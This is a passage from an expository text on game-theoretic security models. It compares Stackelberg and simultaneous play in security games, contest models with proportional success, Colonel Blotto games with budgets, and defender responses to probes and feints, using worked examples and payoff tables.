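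The proof starts with the simultaneous game. A defender strategy is *minimax* if it holds the attacker's best average payoff down to E*. In a security game with one attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies. To show this, Korzhyk and colleagues construct a zero-sum version of the game by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. The attacker's incentives stay the same. The defender's incentive to cover a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the benefit of coverage. This benefit is D_i in the original game and A_i in the zero-sum version, where A_i is the amount by which coverage lowers the attacker's payoff. Multiplying each attack probability by D_i/A_i, and then rescaling so that they add up to 1, gives the defender the same preferences in the zero-sum version as in the original. Each equilibrium of one game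 therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same defender strategy but different attack probabilities. Nash and minimax strategies coincide in zero-sum games, so the defender's Nash and minimax strategies also coincide in the original game.

The equilibria are also *interchangeable*. If the defender plays its strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker plays his from another, the result is again an equilibrium. Zero-sum games have this property, and the correspondence with the zero-sum twin preserves it. The defender therefore does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

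The last part of the proof, on the Stackelberg game, assumes that when a resource covers several targets on one *schedule*, such as a patrol route, the defender may leave out any part of that schedule. Suppose that some Stackelberg strategy is not minimax, so that it leaves the attacker with more than E*. A minimax strategy would give more coverage to each of the targets the attacker then finds most attractive. The defender can start from that minimax strategy and reduce the coverage of just these targets until each gives the attacker very slightly more than E*. The attacker still prefers them to all other targets, but they are better covered than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy. The defender is better off whichever of them the attacker chooses, so the original strategy was not its best commitment.

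The result covers the defender's strategy, but the defender's payoff can still depend on whether the attacker observes that strategy. In another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching him, depending on the target. The defender has one resource and gets nothing from an uncovered attack. Its best strategy in either game is to cover each target a third of the time. If it commits first, it can cover the third target slightly less to draw the attack there, for an expected payoff of about 3 × 1/3 = 1. In the simultaneous game, the attacker must choose the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because otherwise the defender would move its resource. The defender's expected payoff is then only 6/11.

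### Airports and air marshals

Since 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR, built on a Stackelberg model, to place road checkpoints and assign dog teams to terminals. The equivalence applies here because the resources are interchangeable and each covers a single target at a time rather than a schedule of several. The defender's strategy is also unique unless some target gives the attacker a payoff of exactly E* when fully covered, in which case the defender may have resources left over and several equally good ways to use them. The airport police can therefore adopt the Stackelberg strategy without first determining whether an attacker is watching, as long as they have a good estimate of the attacker's payoffs and an attacker who was not watching would play an equilibrium strategy.

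IRIS, a similar program for the US Federal Air Marshals Service, assigns armed marshals to flights. The proof does not cover these marshals, because each one flies a tour that has to return to its starting point and so cannot protect the outward flight and skip the return. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could travel on some flights as an ordinary passenger. He would have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it, which they regard as difficult to achieve.

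The following example has one resource and two fixed patrols. One covers targets 1 and 2, and the other covers targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (uncovered, covered) | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Defender (uncovered, covered) | 9, 10 | −3, −2 | 0, 1 |

If both sides move at the same time, the attacker never chooses target 3 or 4, because he gets more from target 2 even when it is covered. The defender therefore always sends its resource to targets 1 and 2. The attacker then gets 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, so he attacks target 2 and the defender gets −2.

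As leader, the defender wants an attack on target 1. If it patrols the first pair with probability p, the attacker gets 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2, so he prefers target 1 as long as p is below one half. To keep target 1 attractive, the defender therefore spends half its time guarding two targets that the attacker doesn't want, and gets about 9.5.

If the patrol could skip target 1, the defender could avoid this waste by covering target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would then get 3 from attacking either target, and the defender would get almost 9⅔ by slightly reducing its coverage of target 1. The two-thirds coverage is also a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires. But in equilibrium an attacker who could not see the defender's strategy would attack target 2 and the defender would get −2, so the defender benefits greatly from the attacker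 seeing its strategy.

To see how often fixed schedules matter, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of resources and schedules. They computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game and tested whether any attacker strategy would form a Nash equilibrium with it. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had no such attacker strategy, and this share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. This is encouraging for IRIS because air marshals mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from. But the payoffs were random, and the test counted how often the strategies differed without measuring how much the defender would lose as a result.

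### Ties that the defender cannot break

By convention, an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. This assumes that a tiny change in coverage would be enough to make him strictly prefer that target. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a change may not exist when schedules are fixed. In one of its examples, a single resource can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4.

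| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (uncovered, covered) | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 3, −3 | 4, −8 |
| Defender (uncovered, covered) | −1, 1 | 0, 100 | −2, 2 | −3, 30 |

The standard solution divides the resource equally between the two patrols. The attacker then gets an average of 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from target 4. The solution assumes he breaks the tie by attacking target 2, which gives the defender 50, but target 2 is never his only best choice. With slightly less coverage of the first group he strictly prefers target 3, and with slightly more he prefers target 1. In both cases the defender gets about 0. The defender can get about 8.8 by covering the first group with probability just over 9/14, which leads the attacker to choose target 4.

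Guo and colleagues call the best outcome that a defender can bring about an *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. They prove that the problem disappears if the defender may leave out parts of a schedule, as long as the target it wants attacked has some coverage. The problem does not arise for the dog teams in Los Angeles. In random games with 400 to 800 targets and a few dozen long patrols, the standard solution overstated the defender's payoff in 18% to 38% of cases, depending on the setting, but recommended an inferior strategy in only 4% to 14%. Overstating the payoff matters when an agency uses the model to decide how many patrol boats to buy. Computing the corrected solution takes almost no extra time.

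These figures are much less reassuring than those of Korzhyk and colleagues. The two studies measure different things, and their patrols also differ. In Guo and colleagues' study, each patrol covers between 24 and 42 targets, and the defender has at most 30 patrols to choose from. The defender therefore has little freedom to adjust the coverage of one target without affecting many others.

### Two attacks at once

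The equivalence also depends on the attacker making only one attack. In the next example, also from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one resource that can cover any target, and the attacker hits two different targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (uncovered, covered) | 6, 5 | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Defender (uncovered, covered) | −2, 0 | −10, −9 | −1, 0 |

Attacking target 1 gives the attacker at least 5, more than he can get from any other target, so he always attacks it. If both sides move at once, the defender takes the attacks as given. Covering target 1 is certain to save the defender 2, while covering either of the others saves at most 1, so the defender always covers target 1. The attacker uses his other attack on target 2, which gives him 4 compared with 3 at target 3, and the defender gets 0 − 10 = −10.

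As leader, the defender can use coverage to influence where the attacks go. It mainly wants to keep the attacker away from target 2, where it would lose at least 9 from an attack even if the target were covered. Covering target 2 half the time lowers the attacker's average payoff there to 3, the same as at an uncovered target 3, so very slightly more coverage sends him to target 3. The defender uses the other half of its resource on target 1, where it loses 1 on average, and loses another 1 at target 3, for a total payoff of −2.

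The defender gains 8 by leading because coverage can deter an attack as well as limit the damage. In the simultaneous game, coverage can only limit the damage, because the attacker cannot respond to coverage he does not see. With a single attack, the equilibrium attack probabilities adjust until damage limitation leads the defender to the same coverage as deterrence. With two attacks, they may not be able to adjust enough, because no target's attack probability can exceed 1. This limit is also why the rescaling in the proof can fail.

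In the random games, the share in which the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy rose sharply when the number of attacks increased from one to two, and it stayed high with three across a wide range of settings. It would eventually fall with more attacks, because the defender can't influence which targets are hit if the attacker can hit them all. Even when the two strategies agree, the defender may have to know how many attacks to expect. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' games with two targets, the defender should always cover the attacker's preferred target if there will be one attack, but should always cover the other target if both will be hit.

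Leading is most valuable when the attacker can make several attacks, but the best commitment is then also hardest to find. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gave a polynomial-time method for computing a Nash equilibrium of such games and proved that computing a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large cases is unlikely to exist.

### An attacker who may or may not be watching

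Korzhyk and colleagues cite some evidence that attackers gather information before they attack, including studies of how terrorists plan attacks and a training manual according to which much of the necessary information comes from public sources. They accept that observation may be costly or impossible. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, considers an attacker who can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

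Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the defender commits to a lottery and the attacker sees its probabilities with chance p_obs. The defender does not know whether the attacker has seen them. The model is the Stackelberg game when p_obs = 1 and the simultaneous game when p_obs = 0. A strategy that is optimal for the defender in both games is also an equilibrium strategy for every p_obs in between. The defender cannot gain by changing it, because it is the best commitment against an attacker who sees the probabilities and a best reply to the strategy of one who does not.

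When the strategies differ, even a small chance of being observed can justify playing as a leader. In the game with two attacks, suppose that an attacker who is not watching hits targets 1 and 2, as he would in the simultaneous game. The defender's Stackelberg strategy yields −10.5 instead of −10 if the attacker is not watching, and −2 if he is. The defender should therefore use it whenever the chance of being watched exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

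The answer can also be neither of the two strategies. Korzhyk gives the following example, which is not a security game. The leader's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

A follower who sees the leader play Up with probability 8/9 will choose Far left, which gives the leader an average of about 9.1. By symmetry, the leader gets the same by playing Down with probability 8/9. If the follower cannot see anything, the leader plays Up and Down equally often in the only equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.5.

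Now suppose the follower sees the probabilities 99% of the time. The leader should still lean strongly one way. But if it always leaned towards Up, a follower who saw nothing would choose Far left, where Down pays the leader more. The leader could then do better by leaning towards Down, which would pay more when the follower sees nothing and no less when he sees the probabilities. The same argument rules out always leaning towards Down. In equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two lotteries to commit to. Neither the Stackelberg strategy nor the Nash strategy has this form, even though p_obs is almost 1.

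### Noisy observation

In the p_obs model, an attacker either sees the defender's probabilities exactly or sees nothing. A real observer may also be mistaken. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of moving first. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) illustrates this argument with a game in which two firms each choose S or C.

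| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower's best reply is to copy the leader's move. If she sees that move perfectly, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. In the simultaneous game, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

Suppose instead that the follower receives a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader plays S, she will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which she is certain of S. She can be certain of C in equilibrium, because the leader gains nothing by playing S against a follower who ignores the report. The only pure-strategy equilibrium outcome is therefore that of the simultaneous game.

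van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower plays S after a report of S. After a report of C, it is equally likely that the leader really played C and that the report is wrong, so she is indifferent and plays S about 49% of the time. This gives the leader just enough reason not to play C more often. Its average payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation, and it approaches 4.80 as the noise disappears. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except when payoffs happen to coincide in special ways, small noise always leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes approximately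 intact.

This leaves open which equilibrium people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, found that learning processes often lead to the one without a first-mover advantage. Huck and Müller tested the question on students, with 20 leaders in each condition and five rounds of play against changing opponents. With 1% noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Larger errors thus made the leaders more hesitant at first, but experience moved play towards the Stackelberg outcome in both conditions, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. An attacker who strikes only once cannot gain this experience through repeated play.

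The cost of observation creates a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's move were unobservable when the follower has to pay even a little to see it. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment.

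These objections are much weaker for a defender like the Los Angeles airport police. They apply to leaders who would act differently if unobserved, and the airport's Stackelberg strategy is already a best reply in the simultaneous game. They matter much more in the game with two attacks, where the defender covers target 2 for deterrence but would prefer to move that coverage to target 1 if it could do so unseen. Such a defender may need to make its patrols easy for attackers to observe.

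People also process what they see imperfectly. Korzhyk and colleagues report that in experiments by Pita and colleagues, human attackers chose targets after limited observation of the defender. The most successful defence was computed by assuming that people's estimates of its probabilities are biased.

### Reasons for secrecy

These results seem to conflict with the habits of security agencies, which tend to hide what they do. Part of the explanation is that a defender who chooses by lottery must keep each day's draw secret. But hiding the probabilities would make the defender worse off by 8 in the game with two attacks.

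In a 2010 article on homeland security, Zhuang and Bier examined why defenders might use secrecy and deception. One possible reason is that the attacker may not know the defender's resources and payoffs, as the models in this section assume he does. In the game with three targets and one resource, suppose that an attack costs the attacker 2.5. If he believes that the defender has its one resource, he expects only 2 from an attack and does not attack. If he learned that the defender had no resources, he would attack and get 3. A defender therefore gains by hiding its strength if it is weaker than it looks, and by showing it if it is stronger. An attacker who understands this may take silence as a sign of weakness, so secrecy protects a weak defender best when strong defenders have some other reason to stay silent too.

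## Contests in which success is proportional to effort

The case for hiding or showing strength depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Under the proportional rule, the order of moves matters even when both sides know everything about each other, and the defender's best order depends on which side has more at stake.

### One target and costly effort

Suppose two sides contest a single target, which is worth V₁ to side 1 and V₂ to side 2. Side 1 spends effort x, side 2 spends effort y, and side 1 wins with probability x/(x + y). Each unit of effort costs 1, whether or not it leads to a win. The expected payoffs are therefore

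V₁x/(x + y) − x for side 1 and V₂y/(x + y) − y for side 2.

If one side pays more per unit of effort, dividing the value it places on the target by its unit cost returns the game to this form. A side is therefore *strong* in this model if it values the target highly or can produce effort cheaply. Unlike in a Blotto game, where an unused budget is worth nothing, each side keeps the money it doesn't spend, so both can gain if both spend less.

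Some real contests follow the proportional rule closely. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* describes a race to find an opening in which the two sides search independently and the attacker's discovery rate is proportional to his effort. If both discovery rates stay constant over time, the probability that the attacker finds the opening first is his rate divided by the sum of the two rates. He also pays for his effort in advance, as in the contest above. His prize, V, grows with the time the opening stays usable, so a defender who repairs damage quickly reduces it.

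When both sides move at once, each raises its effort until one more unit would add exactly 1 to its expected winnings. This gives two conditions:

V₁y/(x + y)² = 1 and V₂x/(x + y)² = 1.

Dividing one by the other shows that x/y = V₁/V₂, so the efforts are in the same proportion as the values. Side 1 spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). Its payoff is

V₁³/(V₁ + V₂)²,

and side 2's payoff is V₂³/(V₁ + V₂)². Neither side randomises, because each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before and there is a single best amount.

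Now let side 1 lead. Side 2 sees x before choosing y, and its condition for the best reply gives y = √(V₂x) − x, or nothing at all if x is V₂ or more. The two efforts then add up to √(V₂x), so the leader wins with probability √(x/V₂) and expects V₁√(x/V₂) − x. This is largest at x = V₁²/(4V₂). If V₁ is at most 2V₂, the payoffs are

V₁²/(4V₂) for the leader and (V₂ − V₁/2)²/V₂ for the follower.

If the leader's value for the target, V₁, is more than twice the follower's, V₂, the leader spends V₂. The follower then stays out, and the leader's payoff is V₁ − V₂.

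Take a defender who values the target at 2 and an attacker who values it at 1.

| | Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Defender leads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker leads | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

When the defender values the target at 2 and the attacker values it at 1, the defender does best by following, next best by leading, and worst when both move at once. If the values are swapped, the defender gets 0.125 by leading, 0.111 in simultaneous play and 0 by following, so it should lead. If both sides value the target equally, each gets a quarter of that value whether they move in turn or at once.

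### How a leader deters or provokes

The follower's best reply, √(V₂x) − x, first rises and then falls as the leader's effort x increases, because a small effort takes little to beat and fighting a large one takes more than the target is worth. A follower who values the target at 1 spends 0.22 against an effort of 0.1 and 0.25 against an effort of 0.25, which is the most it will ever spend. It spends only 0.21 against 0.5 and nothing against 1.

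In simultaneous play, the side with the higher value already exerts more effort than the amount that provokes the greatest resistance. Any further effort discourages the opponent, so this side exerts more effort when it moves first. The side with the lower value exerts less than that amount. If it reduces its effort further, the opponent does too, so this side exerts less effort when it moves first. In the example, the defender raises its effort from 0.444 to 1 when it moves first, which drives the attacker out. When the attacker moves first, it lowers its effort from 0.222 to 0.125, and the defender responds with 0.375 instead of 0.444. Dixit described this pattern for favourites and underdogs in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987).

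Moving first is again never worse for the leader than moving simultaneously, because the leader can always choose the effort it would make in the simultaneous game. The follower does better than in the simultaneous game if the leader is the weaker side, because it then faces less effort, and worse if the leader is the stronger side.

Moving first can also let one side drive the other out of the contest. Hausken and Bier found that, in a two-sided contest under the proportional rule, neither side withdraws if they move simultaneously, but one may withdraw if they move in turn. If one side spent nothing in simultaneous play, the other would need only a tiny effort to win, and the side that spent nothing would then do better by competing. This argument fails if the leader has already spent enough to deter the other side and can't take it back. In Hausken and Bier's model with several attackers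 of different strengths, one particularly strong attacker can cause the others to withdraw.

### Which order the players would choose

So far, neither side has chosen when to move. Suppose instead that each side decides in advance whether to move early or late, and that they move simultaneously if they choose the same time. If the defender values the target at 2 and the attacker values it at 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the defender's listed first.

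| | Attacker early | Attacker late |
|---|---|---|
| Defender early | 0.889, 0.111 | 1, 0 |
| Defender late | 1.125, 0.125 | 0.889, 0.111 |

The attacker does better by moving early, whatever the defender does. The defender foresees this and chooses to move late. Baik and Shogren reached this result in a 1992 comment on Dixit's article, as did Leininger in *More Efficient Rent-Seeking* (1993). A favourite who had to move first would overspend, as Dixit said, but one with a choice would let the underdog go first. The formulas above give the same ranking for every pair of unequal values. Both sides prefer this order to simultaneous play because it reduces their combined effort, from 0.667 to 0.5 in this example.

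The defender gains from waiting only if the attacker can commit to a small effort and can't add to it after the defender responds. Once the defender has responded with 0.375, the attacker could increase his payoff from 0.125 to 0.150 by raising his effort from 0.125 to about 0.237. The defender would then get only 0.85, less than the 0.889 it gets in simultaneous play. A defender who expects this will not reduce its effort to 0.375.

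A large effort is easier to commit to than a small one. A defender that has built a wall can't get the money back when the attacker gives up, even though it would then prefer to have spent less. In practice, a strong defender may therefore find it easier to secure the payoff of 1 from leading than the payoff of 1.125 from following.

With more players, the advantages also depend on who coordinates with whom. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) studies contests among three players who move in sequence. When a single attacker moves first, the two defenders can gain a strategic advantage only if they decide together how much to arm. When two attackers move first against a single defender, the attackers can gain one only if they decide separately. Hinnosaar (2024), who characterised the equilibria of a general class of sequential contests, suggests that earlier work concentrated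 on simultaneous models partly because each additional period makes the analysis more complex.

### Several targets without a defence budget

If neither side has a fixed budget, and the values and costs of several targets add up, each target is a separate contest. Spending more on one target doesn't reduce what is available for the others, so the one-target formulas apply to each. A defender who could choose the order of moves separately for each target would want to move second on the targets where it is stronger and first on the rest.

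Zhuang and Bier's *Balancing terrorism and natural disasters* (2007) is an early comparison of sequential and simultaneous play in a model of this kind. Effort reduces each side's payoff, and neither side has a budget limit. The attacker chooses how much effort to make, not only whether to attack, and the defender must also protect itself against natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier found that when the defender moves first, extra defence can make the attacker try harder, to make up for a lower chance of success, or less hard, because attacking has become less profitable. These are the rising and falling parts of the follower's reply. Natural disasters don't respond to defence, so the best balance between the two kinds of protection depends on whether extra defence raises or lowers the attacker's effort.

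Iliaev, Oren and Segev (2023), in *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments*, gave the attacker, but not the defender, a budget. The defender divides its spending among several information assets to minimise the expected damage plus the cost of defence. The attacker tries to maximise the expected damage minus its own expenses, and both sides place the same value on each asset. Iliaev and colleagues compared a game in which the attacker sees the defender's investments with one in which it does not, and derived an upper bound on how much the defender can save by moving first. The bound is tight, meaning that any smaller value would be false in some case.

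The one-target contest illustrates how large such savings can be and where they come from. Suppose the attacker's budget is too large to constrain him, and attack is expensive enough to make the defender ten times as strong, with V₁ = 10 and V₂ = 1. In simultaneous play, the defender spends 0.83 and expects damage of 0.91, for a total of 1.74. If it leads, it spends 1 and the attacker stays away, which saves 42%. As the defender's relative strength grows, its spending and its expected damage in simultaneous play both approach V₂. Leading removes the damage for about the same spending, so the saving approaches one half but never reaches it. When the defender is only twice as strong, as in the earlier example, leading reduces its total from 1.11 to 1, a saving of 10%.

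This saving can disappear if the attacker's budget is small. If the attacker in the ten-to-one case can spend at most 0.01, he spends all of it whether or not he sees the defence. In both games, the defender does best to spend 0.31 and accept expected damage of 0.32. The defender could still deter him by spending 1, but this would cost more than the defence and the expected damage combined. Publicising a defence therefore saves most against attackers who could afford to spend much more than they currently do.

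### Fixed budgets on both sides

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) limits both sides to fixed budgets and lets them value the targets differently. The leader divides a budget of x_a over n targets, and the follower divides a budget of x_b over the same targets. Each side receives its value for each target multiplied by its share of the total effort there, and its payoff is the sum of these amounts. Unspent resources are worth nothing, so the leader can no longer persuade the follower to save resources and can only influence where the follower spends them.

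The order of moves makes no difference if the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's is the same for every target. Each side then divides its budget among the targets in proportion to their values, and its share of the total value equals its share of the combined budgets. In the earlier game, where a defender with 10 units and an attacker with 5 compete for ten equal targets, the attacker now expects to win 3.33 targets whoever moves first. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the attacker won 2.5 when the defender's allocation was hidden and 4 when it was visible.

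The minimax theorem explains why the order of moves no longer matters. When both sides place the same relative values on the targets, rescaling the payoffs makes the game zero-sum, apart from a constant. The game also has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, so the maximin and the minimax from the guard game coincide, and neither side benefits from seeing the other's allocation. Secretly randomising would hurt the defender, because the attacker gains more from a reduction in defence than he loses from an equal increase. If the defender put either 0.5 or 1.5 units on a target with equal probability, an attacker with 0.5 units there would win 37.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% against a steady 1 unit.

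When relative values differ, the follower starts with the target where effort brings the highest return. The first bit of effort on target j returns v_bj/x_aj per unit, where v_bj is the follower's value for the target and x_aj is the leader's effort there. As the follower adds effort, the return falls until it matches that of the next-best target, and the follower then divides further effort between the two so that their returns stay equal. It adds more targets in the same way until its budget runs out, so some targets may receive nothing.

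In an example from the same paper, the leader values two targets at 1 and 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5 and has a budget of 1. If the leader is an attacker with a budget of 0.5, and the follower is a defender who sees the attacker's allocation before responding, the attacker does best by committing 0.136 to target 1 and 0.364 to target 2. The defender's marginal return is then initially about 7.4 on target 1 and 1.4 on target 2. The defender puts about 0.18 on target 1, which lowers the marginal return there to 1.4, and then divides the rest between the two targets, for a total of 0.559 on target 1 and 0.441 on target 2.

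Liu and colleagues compared this outcome with simultaneous play at two budget ratios. The table adds the case in which the defender leads, calculated with their method.

| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget 0.5, both at once | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| Attacker's budget 0.5, attacker leads | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| Attacker's budget 0.5, defender leads | 2.279 | 1.272 |
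| Attacker's budget 2, both at once | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| Attacker's budget 2, attacker leads | 4.915 | 0.657 |
| Attacker's budget 2, defender leads | 4.402 | 0.668 |

A defender with twice the attacker's budget who sees the attack and responds optimally does 12% worse than one who cannot see it, because the attacker knows the defender will respond. In simultaneous play, the attacker puts only 0.025 on target 1, which he hardly values. When he moves first, he puts 0.136 there, which draws the defender's effort on that target up from 0.340 to 0.559 and leaves target 2 more exposed. If the attacker didn't know he was being watched, he would choose his simultaneous allocation, the defender's best reply would be its own simultaneous allocation, and the defender would still get 1.223.

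When the attacker has a budget of 2, the defender gains from following. In simultaneous play, the attacker puts 33% of his budget on target 1. As leader, he puts 27% there and moves the difference to target 2. The defender then concentrates slightly more on target 1, and each side ends up with more of what it values most. The attacker's best commitment also puts 27% on target 1 when his budget is 0.5, although in simultaneous play he would put only 5% there. The simultaneous share rises with his budget and reaches 27% when his budget is about 1.69 times the defender's. At that ratio, the two games have the same outcome. The defender loses by following when the ratio is lower and gains when it is higher.

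With several targets and fixed budgets, moving second hurts a strong defender and helps a weak one. The reverse holds for a single target with costly effort, where a weak leader spends less and the follower can then save money too. With fixed budgets, neither side gains by spending less, so a weak attacker who moves first uses that move to draw the defence away from the target he wants.

The players' preferred order of moves also changes. When the attacker's budget is 0.5, the defender prefers to move early whatever the attacker does, and the attacker then prefers to wait. The defender puts 0.40 on target 1, just enough to keep the attacker away from it entirely, and both sides do better than in simultaneous play. When the attacker's budget is 2, the attacker moves early and the defender waits. The side with the larger budget leads in both cases, whereas the weaker side led in the one-target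 contest. The one-target result therefore does not carry over to fixed budgets, though two cases with the same values don't establish a general rule.

When relative values differ between targets, a Stackelberg equilibrium is rarely also a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues proved that the two can coincide only if the targets have exactly two different relative values and the ratio of the budgets equals a particular number that depends on the values. In security games with a single attack, by contrast, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the defender's Stackelberg strategy was often also a Nash strategy.

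### Finding the best commitment and limiting its value

To choose the best commitment, the leader must anticipate which targets the follower will contest. With 20 targets there are more than a million possible sets, but Liu and colleagues showed that the leader needs to consider only 20 of them. They split each target into smaller ones until the follower values all the pieces equally, and showed that the leader should then put at least as much on a piece it values more as on one it values less. When the original targets are ranked by the leader's value relative to the follower's, the follower therefore contests those at the bottom up to some cutoff and abandons the rest. The leader can solve the problem for each possible cutoff and choose the best result.

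On a target that the follower abandons, the leader's best commitment is just enough to make contesting it unattractive. In the example with two targets, the defender abandons target 2 once the attacker has about 2.8 times the defender's budget. The leader never leaves a target empty, because even a very small effort there forces the follower to divert resources or give up part of the target, and at first this gains the leader more than it loses elsewhere.

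The gain from leading has a simple upper limit. In simultaneous play, a side can always imitate the proportions of the opponent's allocation, which gives it a share x_a/(x_a + x_b) of every target. Its Nash payoff is therefore at least that share of the total value it sees in the targets. Since no commitment can give it more than the total, leading can multiply its payoff by at most

(x_a + x_b)/x_a.

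A leader with twice the follower's budget can gain at most 50%, and in the example above the attacker with a budget of 2 gains about 0.5%. Even a large gain in this sense need not hurt the follower, as that case also shows. For a leader with half the follower's budget, the bound is a factor of 3 and the actual gain is 14%.

The bound becomes very loose for a weak leader, and Liu and colleagues show that the gain itself can grow without limit as the leader's budget shrinks. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 0.1 and a defender has a budget of 1. The defender values target 1 at 1 and target 2 at 0.005, while the attacker values them at 0.001 and 1. If both move at once, the attacker puts almost everything on target 2. Target 1 then needs hardly any protection, so the defender can send nearly its whole budget to target 2, and the attacker wins there only 9% of the time. If the attacker leads,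 he visibly puts a little under half of his budget on target 1. The defender then has to protect target 1, and the attacker wins target 2 69% of the time, more than seven times as often. The defender's payoff falls only from 1.00 to 0.96, because it gives up a target it barely values to protect one it values highly.

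## A defender who acts after seeing a probe

In the lottery Blotto game, an attacker with half the defender's budget gained by moving first because he knew how the defender would respond to his move. A defender who waits for a probe before deciding what to protect risks giving the attacker the same advantage. Whether waiting helps the defender depends on whether the probe commits the attacker to the target he probes, whether the patch arrives in time, whether the attacker can see the patch before he strikes, and whether the defender can still choose not to react.

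### Binding probes and late patches

In the guard game, target A is worth 2, target B is worth 1, and the defender loses 2/3 on average when neither side sees the other's choice. Suppose that the attacker has to cut through a fence to reach either target and has no time to start again at the other. If the guard always hears him in time, the loss is 0. If the guard hears him in time with probability q and otherwise stays at his post, every loss in the original table shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. The best lottery over posts is therefore the same as before, and the expected loss is

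(1 − q) · 2/3.

Suppose the defender can install an alarm on only one target, and the alarm gives timely warning of half the attacks there. For targets worth a and b, the expected loss is ab/(a + b), which is 2/3 without an alarm. An alarm on A changes the targets' effective values from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1, which lowers the loss to 1/2, while an alarm on B changes them to 2 and 1/2, which lowers it to 2/5. The alarm reduces the loss more at B, the less valuable target, because the guard can then spend four fifths of his time at A instead of two thirds.

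A patch can also come too late because resources have to travel. *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021) studies two teams of robots on a network of locations. In each time step, a robot can move to at most one neighbouring location. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the result before moving. The attacker wins as soon as he has more robots than the defender at any location that needs defending. To be safe in the next step, the defender must have at least as many robots at each of these locations as the attacker could bring there in one move.

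Suppose the attacker has 5 robots at a junction one move away from three gates. It could send all 5 to any gate, so the defender needs 5 at each, or 15 in total. If the defender could move after the attacker and reach any gate at once, 5 robots would be enough. The 15 robots must also start within one move of the gates they must hold, so a defender with enough robots can still lose. The defender needs more robots when each attacking robot can reach more places on its next move. Shishika and colleagues regard their order of moves, in which the defender goes first, as the worst case for the defender, since real opponents might move at the same time.

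### Feints

A probe that does not bind the attacker can serve as a feint. Suppose the attacker in the guard game can rattle either door without penalty and then attack either one. If he cannot see the guard's final post, the guard can ignore the noise and choose his post by the usual lottery, which keeps the expected loss at 2/3. If the attacker can see the final post, the guard does best to stay at A, for a loss of 1. A guard who always goes to the rattled door loses 2, as before.

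| Probe | Guard's response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, always noticed in time | Goes to the target | 0 |
| Binding, noticed in time with probability q | Goes to the target if he notices | (1 − q) · 2/3 |
| Feint, final post hidden | Ignores the noise and uses the lottery | 2/3 |
| Feint, final post visible | Stays at A | 1 |
| Feint | Runs to every noise | 2 |

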